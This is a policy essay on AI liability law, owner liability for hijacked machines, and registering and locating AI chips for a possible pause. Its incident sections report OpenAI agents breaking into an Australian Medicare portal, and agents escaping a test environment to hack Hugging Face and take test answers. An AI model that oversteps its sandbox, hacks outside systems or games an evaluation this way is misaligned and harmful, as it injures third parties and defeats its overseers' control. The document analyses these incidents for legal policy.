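Tort law in the United States is mainly state law. In October 2025, California's governor approved the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a short change to the state's tort law. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls its prohibition narrow but targeted.

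AB 316 covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.law), these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or show that someone else was more at fault. The law gives victims no new right to sue and does not rank developers, modifiers and users by liability.

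If the victims of the identity-stealing agent in Weil's example sued in California, AB 316 would bar both the user and the developer from pleading that the agent had acted alone. The user could still argue that no reasonable user would have expected the thefts. If that argument succeeded, the victims would have to show that the developer was careless or had sold a defective product, which they might fail to do.

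### An audit is evidence, not a shield

The March 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm from AI certified by a private body that the state's attorney general had approved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under another early version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

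The governor signed a much weaker law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which requires a state agency to set up a scheme for recognising expert AI auditors by 1 January 2028. Developers don't have to use these auditors. Auditors may charge the companies they assess, but only at reasonable market rates and never on terms that depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

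The law therefore gives an audited developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour. A good audit could still influence a trial, since a jury deciding what reasonable care means may give it a lot of weight. The value of that evidence will depend on how well auditors can detect dangerous behaviour, and the law leaves them and the agency to work out how to do so.

### Congress has two opposite models

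Two bills in the US Senate would change AI liability in opposite directions. In September 2025 Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

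Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had introduced the RISE Act three months earlier. It covers AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve clients. A developer that published detailed documentation of its model would be immune from civil claims over the model's errors, unless it had acted recklessly or worse. The professional would remain responsible for checking the AI's work. This is the closest American proposal to Buterin's order of liability, although it covers only users who have expertise and usually insurance. His reply to the judgment-proof problem is strongest for these users.

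Bills lapse at the end of the Congress that received them, so both must pass by 3 January 2027 or start again.

Other proposals would stop states from making their own rules. In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many of them and to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. That would protect developers much as Buterin wants to, but users would be no more able to pay damages.

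### What courts have decided about chatbots

A Canadian case shows how a deployer can be liable. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. California's AB 316 now forbids much the same argument.

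Developers have had mixed results in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes and he had not believed the claim, so it caused no harm.

Lawsuits over suicides have put developers under more pressure. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs role-playing chatbots, and Google, which had close ties to the company, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided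 whether the design was defective. The ruling will probably still encourage others to sue, but it doesn't bind other courts.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing among other things that Adam had broken its terms of use. User liability cannot help in such cases, because the user is the victim. Buterin proposed it mainly for harm that a user's AI does to other people, but the leading chatbot lawsuits concern harm that chatbots may have done to their own users.

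### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

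An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that the models were looking up answers during an internal evaluation. OpenAI was therefore the user, the deployer and the developer, so it would be the first party to face liability under Buterin's rule, Weil's or the EU's. The case cannot show which rule is better, but it does show what a lawsuit needs besides a party to hold liable.

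The Australian government is the obvious claimant, but its loss seems small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government could claim the cost of investigating the breach and securing the system. It also decided to move the data to a newer platform, but OpenAI could argue that the portal was already out of date. Patients appear to have no loss to claim for.

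Strict product liability would not help the government either. The EU directive compensates only individuals, and Australia's product safety law mainly covers injury and damage to private property. The government could sue in California, where AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agent acted on its own. The government would still have to prove carelessness, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial loss. The main federal hacking statute allows civil claims for the cost of responding to a break-in, but only for intentional access without authorisation, and OpenAI maintains that its models "took actions we did not intend".

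Criminal law has the same difficulty. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that criminal liability commonly depends on knowledge and intent, and that an AI system is not a legal person. Some specialists wanted charges anyway, according to the headline of Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). Australia's federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a compilation of press reports, claimed that the agent had broken no current law, but no court has considered that.

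The victim also did not know about the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed a public mailbox on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. Liability gives a company much less reason to be careful if it can expect most victims never to know whom to sue.

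White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in October. That month OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

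Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation was only that the government "consider" it, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Officials will also examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI misconduct. Such an offence could avoid the problem of intent because it would depend on whether the company had taken adequate precautions. OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the June breach, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

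### How close this comes to Buterin's order

The table sets out the main rules for each party, with the two American bills for comparison.

| Jurisdiction or bill | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | National fault rules | National fault rules; strict liability if it counts as a manufacturer | Strict liability for defects, except non-commercial open source |
| California | Negligence; cannot plead that the AI acted alone | Same as the user, with possible product liability | Same as the deployer; an audit is only evidence |
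| Australia | Negligence | Negligence | Negligence; strict liability for some unsafe products; new regulator planned |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | No new liability | Liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system | Liable for defective design and inadequate warnings |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Professionals stay responsible for their work | No general change | Immune from claims over errors if it documents its model |

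European law largely reverses Buterin's order of liability for the injuries it covers. It matches his view on two points, exempting non-commercial open-source developers and holding companies responsible for products they continue to control. California law is closer to neutral, since its ban on blaming the AI applies to all three parties. In practice, an injured person there will usually sue whoever has money, often the developer.

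The RISE Act and the White House's proposal come closest to Buterin's preference by protecting developers, but neither gives users a new reason to demand safer products. If Congress removed developers' secondary liability without requiring users to carry insurance, victims could have a valid claim against a user who cannot pay.

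## Liability for owners of equipment that an AI takes over

Buterin also suggested holding a machine's owner or operator liable if an AI takes over the machine, for example by hacking it, and uses it in "some catastrophically harmful action". This would be another way to find somebody who can pay for the harm. He called the idea under-explored and "very d/acc friendly", because it would give people everywhere a reason to secure the world's infrastructure, especially its computers and biological equipment.

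Owner liability would still work when an army or an anonymous user is to blame, because it does not depend on suing whoever started the AI. It gives owners a reason to make their machines harder to take over, which helps as much against an army's AI as against a criminal's. But Buterin gave the idea only a few sentences, and did not say how careful an owner must be or how thousands of owners would split the damages.

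### How a lawsuit could leave an AI with fewer machines

Suppose a firm that rents out servers may have to pay for a catastrophe that an AI carries out through them. The firm buys insurance, and the insurer scans its network, asks how quickly it installs security updates, and perhaps sends an auditor. If the results are bad, the insurer charges more or refuses cover, so the firm installs updates sooner and switches off unused servers. Once many owners have done this, an AI that tries to spread finds fewer machines it can enter and has to make more attempts, which gives defenders more chances to notice it.

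Insurance has a mixed record of improving security. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had so far done little to improve customers' security. As ransomware losses rose, many insurers began to refuse companies that did not require a second proof of identity at login. This suggests that insurers demand better security once they have lost enough money.

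Insurers also avoid losses that could hit all their customers at once. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. An AI that captures thousands of machines in a week poses a similar risk, so insurers may exclude the event Buterin has in mind.

Even if owners improve their security, the benefit depends on what the AI needs. If it needs 200,000 servers to run copies of itself, cutting the number it can enter from a million to 100,000 would stop it. But if it needs only one laboratory that can make a virus, it would still have ten available after the number of vulnerable laboratories fell from 100 to ten.

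### How much care an owner would owe

In negligence cases, American courts sometimes judge whether an owner took reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. If a precaution costs B, the accident has probability p, and the loss would be L, skipping the precaution is negligent when B < p × L. Since few precautions remove a risk entirely, p should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the accident.

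Suppose our hosting firm could pay a team $200,000 a year to install every security update within a day, and an AI in control of its servers could do $1 billion of harm. The team is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by more than 1 in 5,000. If it lowers the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, it prevents $800,000 of expected harm a year, and a firm that did without it would be negligent. If the probability is only 1 in 100,000 without the team, the team could prevent at most $10,000 of expected harm a year, so the firm could reasonably do without it.

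For a laboratory that makes DNA to order, L might be $100 billion. A $500,000 precaution would then be worth taking if it lowered the yearly risk by as little as 1 in 200,000. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so each side's experts could choose a figure that suited their client. The formula is most useful for very cheap precautions, because almost any plausible probability gives the same answer.

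The laboratory might not take the precaution even if everyone agreed on the numbers. If it is worth $20 million, it could not pay for most of the harm. Under strict liability, spending $500,000 on the precaution would save it money only if doing so lowered the yearly risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. For equipment this dangerous, governments would probably need to inspect the laboratory's security directly.

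Owners can be liable even if they take the same precautions as everyone else. Scher (2006), in *On Doing "Being Reasonable"*, describes a 1932 case in which two barges sank in a storm because their tugs had no radios and missed the warnings. Tug companies were only starting to install radios, but Judge Hand still found the tug owners negligent. By the same reasoning, a court might expect hosting firms to search their own systems for flaws with AI once that becomes cheap, even if most don't yet do so.

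Buterin does not say which legal standard he prefers. The table applies three possible rules to a hosting firm that installs every update within a day but loses control of its servers through a flaw nobody knew about.

| Rule | When an owner pays | Does this firm pay? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Whenever an AI uses its machine in the catastrophe | Yes | Careful owners pay too |
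| Negligence | When it skipped a reasonable precaution | Probably not | Courts judge with hindsight |
| Safe harbour | When it failed to meet a published standard | No, if it met the standard | The standard goes out of date |

Strict liability might lead a laboratory to disconnect its DNA synthesiser from the internet, which a court would rarely require under negligence. But judges are unlikely to adopt strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts probably won't impose it even on AI makers if they consider AI socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, gives a qualified defence of negligence for companies that develop AI models. If those companies were liable only for negligence, it would be odd to impose strict liability on the owner of a server that their AI hacked.

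A safe harbour gives owners certainty. Ohio's, in place since 2018, gives businesses that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. However, an AI that discovers new flaws could break into a firm that had complied fully. The best arrangement is probably strict liability for a few owners of exceptionally dangerous equipment, whom insurers can inspect, and negligence with a safe harbour for everyone else.

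### Dividing $1 billion among 10,000 owners

Suppose an AI causes $1 billion of harm through 10,000 compromised machines. If the owners split the damages equally, each pays $100,000, which is trivial for Amazon but could ruin a dentist whose office computer was compromised.

An owner whose machine is taken over faces a large bill, but the expected cost before any attack is tiny. Suppose the world has 50 million vulnerable machines and a 1% chance each year of such an attack. If it happens, each machine has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being among the 10,000, so its owner should expect to pay 20 cents a year, too little to justify securing it. A hosting firm that runs a million of these machines should expect to pay $200,000 a year, enough to pay for the team in the earlier example. The threat of liability therefore gives companies that manage many machines a reason to secure them, but has almost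 no effect on individual owners.

An equal split also ignores what each machine did. An AI might use 9,999 home cameras to hide its tracks and one laboratory to make a virus, and the laboratory's owner would have had by far the best chance of preventing the disaster. Courts could divide the damages according to each machine's contribution, but that requires good records of the attack. Owners could also argue that they did not cause the harm. If the AI needed only 8,000 of its 10,000 machines, no single owner could have prevented the harm by being more careful.

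Some American states let a victim collect all the damages from any one defendant who shares the blame. Victims there would pursue the richest owner, perhaps a university that owned only three of the machines. Governments could avoid much of this by scanning for vulnerable machines before any catastrophe and charging the companies that run them a small fee for each one.

### What the law already expects of hacked owners

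Lawyers have argued about a milder version of this problem since around 2000, when attackers began using many hijacked computers to flood websites with traffic. Kenneally, who wrote about corporate liability for poor security, expected victims to sue the owners of the hijacked machines for negligence, because victims could do so without identifying the hacker and the owners might have money.

Those victims would have faced serious legal obstacles. According to the National Academies' *Critical Information Infrastructure Protection and the Law* (2003), no American court had yet ruled on whether the owner of a poorly secured network was liable, and the law recognised no duty to strangers harmed through such a network. Courts also tended to refuse compensation for purely financial losses and to treat the hacker's crime as breaking the link between the owner's carelessness and the harm. Goldberg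 and Zipursky (2009) found that courts hold people liable for enabling someone else's wrongdoing only on limited grounds.

Scher thought that victims could overcome the argument that an attacker's crime excuses the owner of the equipment. If tenants warn a landlord that muggers hide in a dark entrance and he does nothing, the mugging doesn't excuse him, because it is what he should have prevented. Attackers constantly probe computers on the internet, so a break-in is just as foreseeable. Scher imagined a company that loses $300,000 in sales and spends $50,000 on an investigation after attackers use another firm's servers against it. He expected the other firm to pay something for the flood of traffic, but perhaps nothing for break-ins to computers that the victim had also failed to secure.

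The few real disputes did little to settle the question. After hackers hijacked the nike.com domain, an internet company called FirstNET threatened to claim compensation from Nike for the resulting traffic, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher. Nike said it had already asked the administrator of its domain for better protection. In 2006 the law firm Butera & Andrews sued IBM, alleging more than 42,000 attempted attacks from IBM's machines. The firm wanted to recover the $61,000 it had spent investigating, Computerworld reported. A federal judge dismissed the case later that year. The firm had relied on hacking statutes that punish deliberate acts, so the ruling offers little guidance on liability for carelessness.

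Owners are more likely to be held liable if they know about the misuse. In 1995 a federal judge in California ruled that an internet provider could be liable for a customer's copyright infringement if it had received a warning and refused to act. The National Academies thought courts could reasonably extend this reasoning to security flaws that a company knew about and ignored. Legislators could begin with a narrow rule that requires an owner who learns that an AI has taken over its machine to disconnect the machine or pay for any harm that follows.

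The European Union relies more on regulation. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers, to manage their security risks. They must give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The most important organisations face maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and their managers can be personally liable. The fines go to the state, so NIS2 gives owners a reason to be careful without making them compensate strangers who are harmed.

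The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to design them securely and to fix flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of the rules apply from December 2027, but the duty to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting applies from September 2026. These obligations address the dentist's problem better than a lawsuit would, because a manufacturer can update a million machines at once.

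### Evidence from payment cards

The payment-card industry has tried something close to equipment-owner liability. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop's computers, the card networks can make the shop's bank reimburse the banks that issued the cards, and the shop's contract usually passes the cost on to the shop. In October 2015 the American networks also began to hold a shop without a chip reader generally liable for the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there.

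Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at American shops with chip readers had fallen by 76% by December 2018. Some of that fraud moved online, and the chips themselves reduced the counterfeiting, but the change in liability gave shops a reason to buy the readers. The experiment succeeded under favourable conditions that an AI takeover does not offer. There was a known fix at a known price, counterfeiting was common enough for shops to notice the cost, and a few companies could enforce the rules by contract.

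Public disclosure seems to have had a smaller effect. In 2011 Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that American laws requiring companies to tell people about data breaches had reduced identity theft from those breaches by about 6%. Such laws expose companies to embarrassment and lawsuits, so the estimate is some evidence that legal pressure improves security. But researchers have yet to show that such pressure could secure enough machines to stop a capable AI.

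### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its servers and took solutions from its database.

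Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder entered through the system that processes datasets, spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend, and reached some internal data and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or the software it distributes.

OpenAI was one of several parties that lost control of equipment during the attack. It could not have fixed a flaw that nobody knew about, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. That would make it much harder to argue that the break-in was unforeseeable.

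The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* says that the application let anyone on the internet run code on it without logging in, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. Modal blocks such access by default and provides tools to restrict it. Adding a login costs almost nothing, so the customer would probably fail the negligence test for almost any value of p × L. Modal would have a good defence, although victims might still prefer to sue it if the customer had no money.

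Hugging Face was a victim, and Buterin's rule would not have made it pay because the attack wasn't catastrophic. But suppose the agents had hidden malicious code in a popular model and caused $1 billion of harm to hospitals that downloaded it. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would owe the hospitals compensation. Under negligence, the hospitals would argue that a company that processes strangers' files should expect some to be malicious. They might also ask why nobody stopped the intruder during the weekend. Hugging Face could reply that the agents had used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws, as OpenAI acknowledged.

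Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. If the agents had belonged to someone who stayed silent, the hospitals might have had nobody else to sue. A fair version of Buterin's rule would let owners recover what they paid from the AI's user, deployer or developer. Owners would then bear the loss only when those parties were unknown or unable to pay.

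### Punishing the victims

Many people will think it unjust to hold owners liable for a crime in which they are victims. SC Magazine, a computer security publication, notes that negligence law expects people to act prudently, but not to guarantee everyone else's safety. A post from the Oxford Internet Institute compares an insecure computer to a gun. An owner whose gun is stolen from a locked safe bears little blame, but one who left it in the driveway bears more. The comparison supports negligence over strict liability, and tighter rules for a DNA synthesiser than for a home camera.

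Small operators may not be able to afford good security, and a hospital that pays damages has less to spend on patients. Security measures can also interfere with care. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann found in 2019 that, after data breaches at American hospitals, patients with chest pain waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart scan, and the death rate among heart attack patients rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. The researchers suspected that security changes made in response to the breaches had slowed doctors down. Legislators could cap what small operators owe, or pay for their security directly, since everyone benefits from it.

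When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is a good argument for Buterin's wish to protect open developers, because owners can hardly be expected to defend themselves against AI without capable AI of their own.

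Liability is harder to assign when the AI exploits a flaw in a vendor's software. Under negligence, the owner would not pay for an unknown flaw, but might pay for ignoring an available update or failing to isolate a vulnerable machine. Under strict liability, the owner would pay the victims and then try to recover the money from the vendor, whose licence usually excludes such claims. European product liability rules apply despite the licence when an individual is hurt, but they don't help a business recover its money.

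Liability could also discourage owners from reporting attacks. Suppose an owner discovers that an AI has used its machine and would owe $100,000 if it reported this, but has only a 10% chance of being caught if it doesn't. Staying silent would be cheaper on average unless the extra penalty for concealment were more than $900,000. If prompt reporting reduced the amount owed to $20,000, an extra penalty of just over $100,000 would be enough. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. A discount for reporting would make such rules easier to enforce.

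Buterin's warning against putting liability everywhere is a good reason to limit the rule to catastrophes. Axios reported that an Australian's AI agent had allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system to get him into a full class, causing another customer to lose her place. Making the studio pay her would do nothing to prevent a disaster, and fear of similar claims might lead many small businesses to move from their own systems to a few large cloud companies. Those companies can spread the cost of security and insurance over millions of machines. The move might make the world's computers safer, but a handful of companies would control more of them, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's description of owner liability as friendly to d/acc.

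## Finding and registering industrial-scale AI hardware

Unlike liability, a soft pause has to stop machines, so somebody must first know which ones count and where they are. Buterin would limit the pause to data-centre hardware, and relied on other people's methods for registering it and checking its location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American export officials had no reliable way to know where chips end up after leaving the country.

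### Where industrial scale begins

Buterin did not say where industrial scale begins. A rule could set the threshold by the type of chip, the number of chips in one place, or the electricity they use.

Chip type is the easiest feature to check. American export rules already list AI chips by performance, and the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress aimed at smuggling, would cover only chips "designed or marketed" for data centres. But a rule based on marketing gives companies a reason to market their products differently, and it doesn't stop a determined buyer from using large numbers of gaming cards instead.

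A limit on cluster size would cover the warehouse. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would allow more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in one place only if inspectors monitor the site. The institute wants to halt the most advanced AI development, potentially for decades. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of simple (8-bit) operations a chip can do each second by the number an H100 can do. A recent Google chip, the TPUv7, can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so seven of them would exceed the limit.

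That threshold is low enough to include many university laboratories. A one- or two-year pause could probably use a higher one, but owners could then stay below it by splitting a large cluster among several buildings connected over a network.

The bigger a cluster is, the harder its electricity use is to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which requires its own substation and a lot of visible cooling equipment. A site with 16 needs about 22 kilowatts, which might be similar to what a restaurant uses.

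The most workable definition of industrial-scale AI hardware is probably any data-centre AI chip in a cluster above a fixed size. Power use would help inspectors look for undeclared clusters.

### How many chips exist and who owns them

Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' figures, since manufacturers rarely publish exact sales. Its January 2026 total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which together draw over 10 gigawatts (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the figure at around 20 million in May.

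The total is rising fast. In October Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch's ownership data, which run to the end of 2025, also give a total of roughly 20 million. If the stock grew at that pace, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The percentages below use 20 million because the estimates of ownership and smuggling stop at 2025.

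Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chip design is just as concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). A government could therefore get most of a list of AI chips from these five owners and learn about nearly all new chips from even fewer designers.

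Registering the hardware would require asking its owners rather than the AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use, and You estimates that the leading laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI compute.

These estimates are good enough to show where the chips are concentrated, but not precise enough to verify a 99% cut. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists an April correction for Oracle's Nvidia chips, which the group had counted twice. The error had inflated the total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is five times the compute a 99% cut would leave running.

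### How a registry would work

A registry would replace estimates with a list of individual chips. Before shipping each chip, the manufacturer would record its serial number and a public key that anyone could use to verify messages signed by that chip. The buyer and seller would both report when a server company buys the chips, and again when a cloud provider acquires the servers. The cloud provider would report which building the chips are in and, later, which have broken or been scrapped.

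Inspectors then compare the list with the chips they find. If owners have destroyed 3,000 of the 100,000 listed chips and inspectors find 95,000, then 2,000 are missing, and the last recorded holder of each has to explain where it went.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a fraction f of an owner's declared chips is missing, the chance that n random checks all find their chip is (1 − f)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip takes 59 checks if 5% are missing and 299 if 1% are missing. The size of the site makes almost no difference, so a small team could check even Google's declared chips. Sampling can't detect chips that the owner never declared.

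Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually starts with a legal sale to a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia. The company relabels the chips, ships them to China and disappears. A registry that relied on reports would still show those chips in Malaysia.

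Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones because investigators have to trace them through old sales records. Scher and colleagues would also use compulsory reporting, power monitoring, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

Governments could also register only new chips and wait until these make up nearly all of the stock. If the stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year and the old chips keep running, new chips will make up 60% of it after one year, 84% after two, 90% after about two and a half, and 99% after about five. That is too slow for the scenario Buterin had in mind, where dangerous AI is perhaps five years away, so governments would have to trace the old chips as well.

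### Checking a chip's location with a signal

Location verification catches false reports of a chip's location by timing a signal. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, then returns it. Another computer can't fake the reply without the key, and the chip can't prepare the reply in advance because it doesn't know the number until it arrives.

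The signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers the distance d twice. If the reply arrives after a time t and the signal's top speed is v, d is at most v × t ÷ 2. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300,000 km a second in empty space, or 6,000 km in 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies within that time must therefore be within 3,000 km. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to 2,000 km. A careful inspector would use the larger figure, since a smuggler might send the signal by radio or satellite.

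Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, which has a landmark server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a reply from there takes at least 17 milliseconds. If the chip replies in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. If it replies in 20, it might be in Shenzhen, and the inspector can try again when the network is quieter, use a second landmark server, or send somebody to look.

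Indirect cable routes and network traffic add delays, which can make a chip look farther away than it is but never nearer. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring the network delay separately and treating the time the chip takes to sign as small, probably under a millisecond, or constant. Subtracting these allowances is risky, because every millisecond wrongly subtracted shrinks the apparent distance by 150 km.

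Checking a chip's location by how quickly it replies to a server works less well near borders. The Chinese city of Nanning is only about 330 km from Hanoi, so a landmark server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Nanning.

A fast reply proves only that the chip's key is nearby. If a thief copies the key out of the chip, any computer in Kuala Lumpur can send the reply while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. A Chinese company may be renting it legally over the internet, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the total rented this way by Chinese companies to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Who rents a chip matters for export controls but hardly at all for a pause, which would stop the chip regardless.

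A bigger problem is that an owner can disconnect a chip from the internet, after which it never replies but works just as well. The registry would therefore need to require an inspection whenever a chip doesn't reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that timing checks also show little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using the checks to decide where to send inspectors or request video tours, which cost less than visits but which owners could fake with AI.

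IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that software-only location verification would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reported that the technology already had commercial uses and had worked in a demonstration on H100s.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among its sponsors in the House. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips that go abroad. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June would accept several kinds:

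- regular inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, usually from an American company that keeps control of them;
- signal-timing checks, or "pings", through a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce finds reliable enough.

Commerce would have to issue its final rule within a year of the bill becoming law. It could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which would be the start of a registry.

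Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, but it probably will. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, November 2026) reported that the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final version along with two other chip bills, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. Both chambers still have to vote on the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

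The bill would do much less than a soft pause requires. It would cover chips that cross a border or change hands abroad, but not chips inside the United States, where most of the big cloud companies' chips probably are. The Commerce Department could waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage. Most importantly, the bill would help officials find chips but wouldn't let them switch any off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to run an advanced chip.

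The bill's June text provides only that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch, and it leaves the department's other export powers alone. Supporters stress this limit, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates it by claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A future government that wanted Buterin's switch would need to find the authority for it elsewhere, but this bill would not prevent that.

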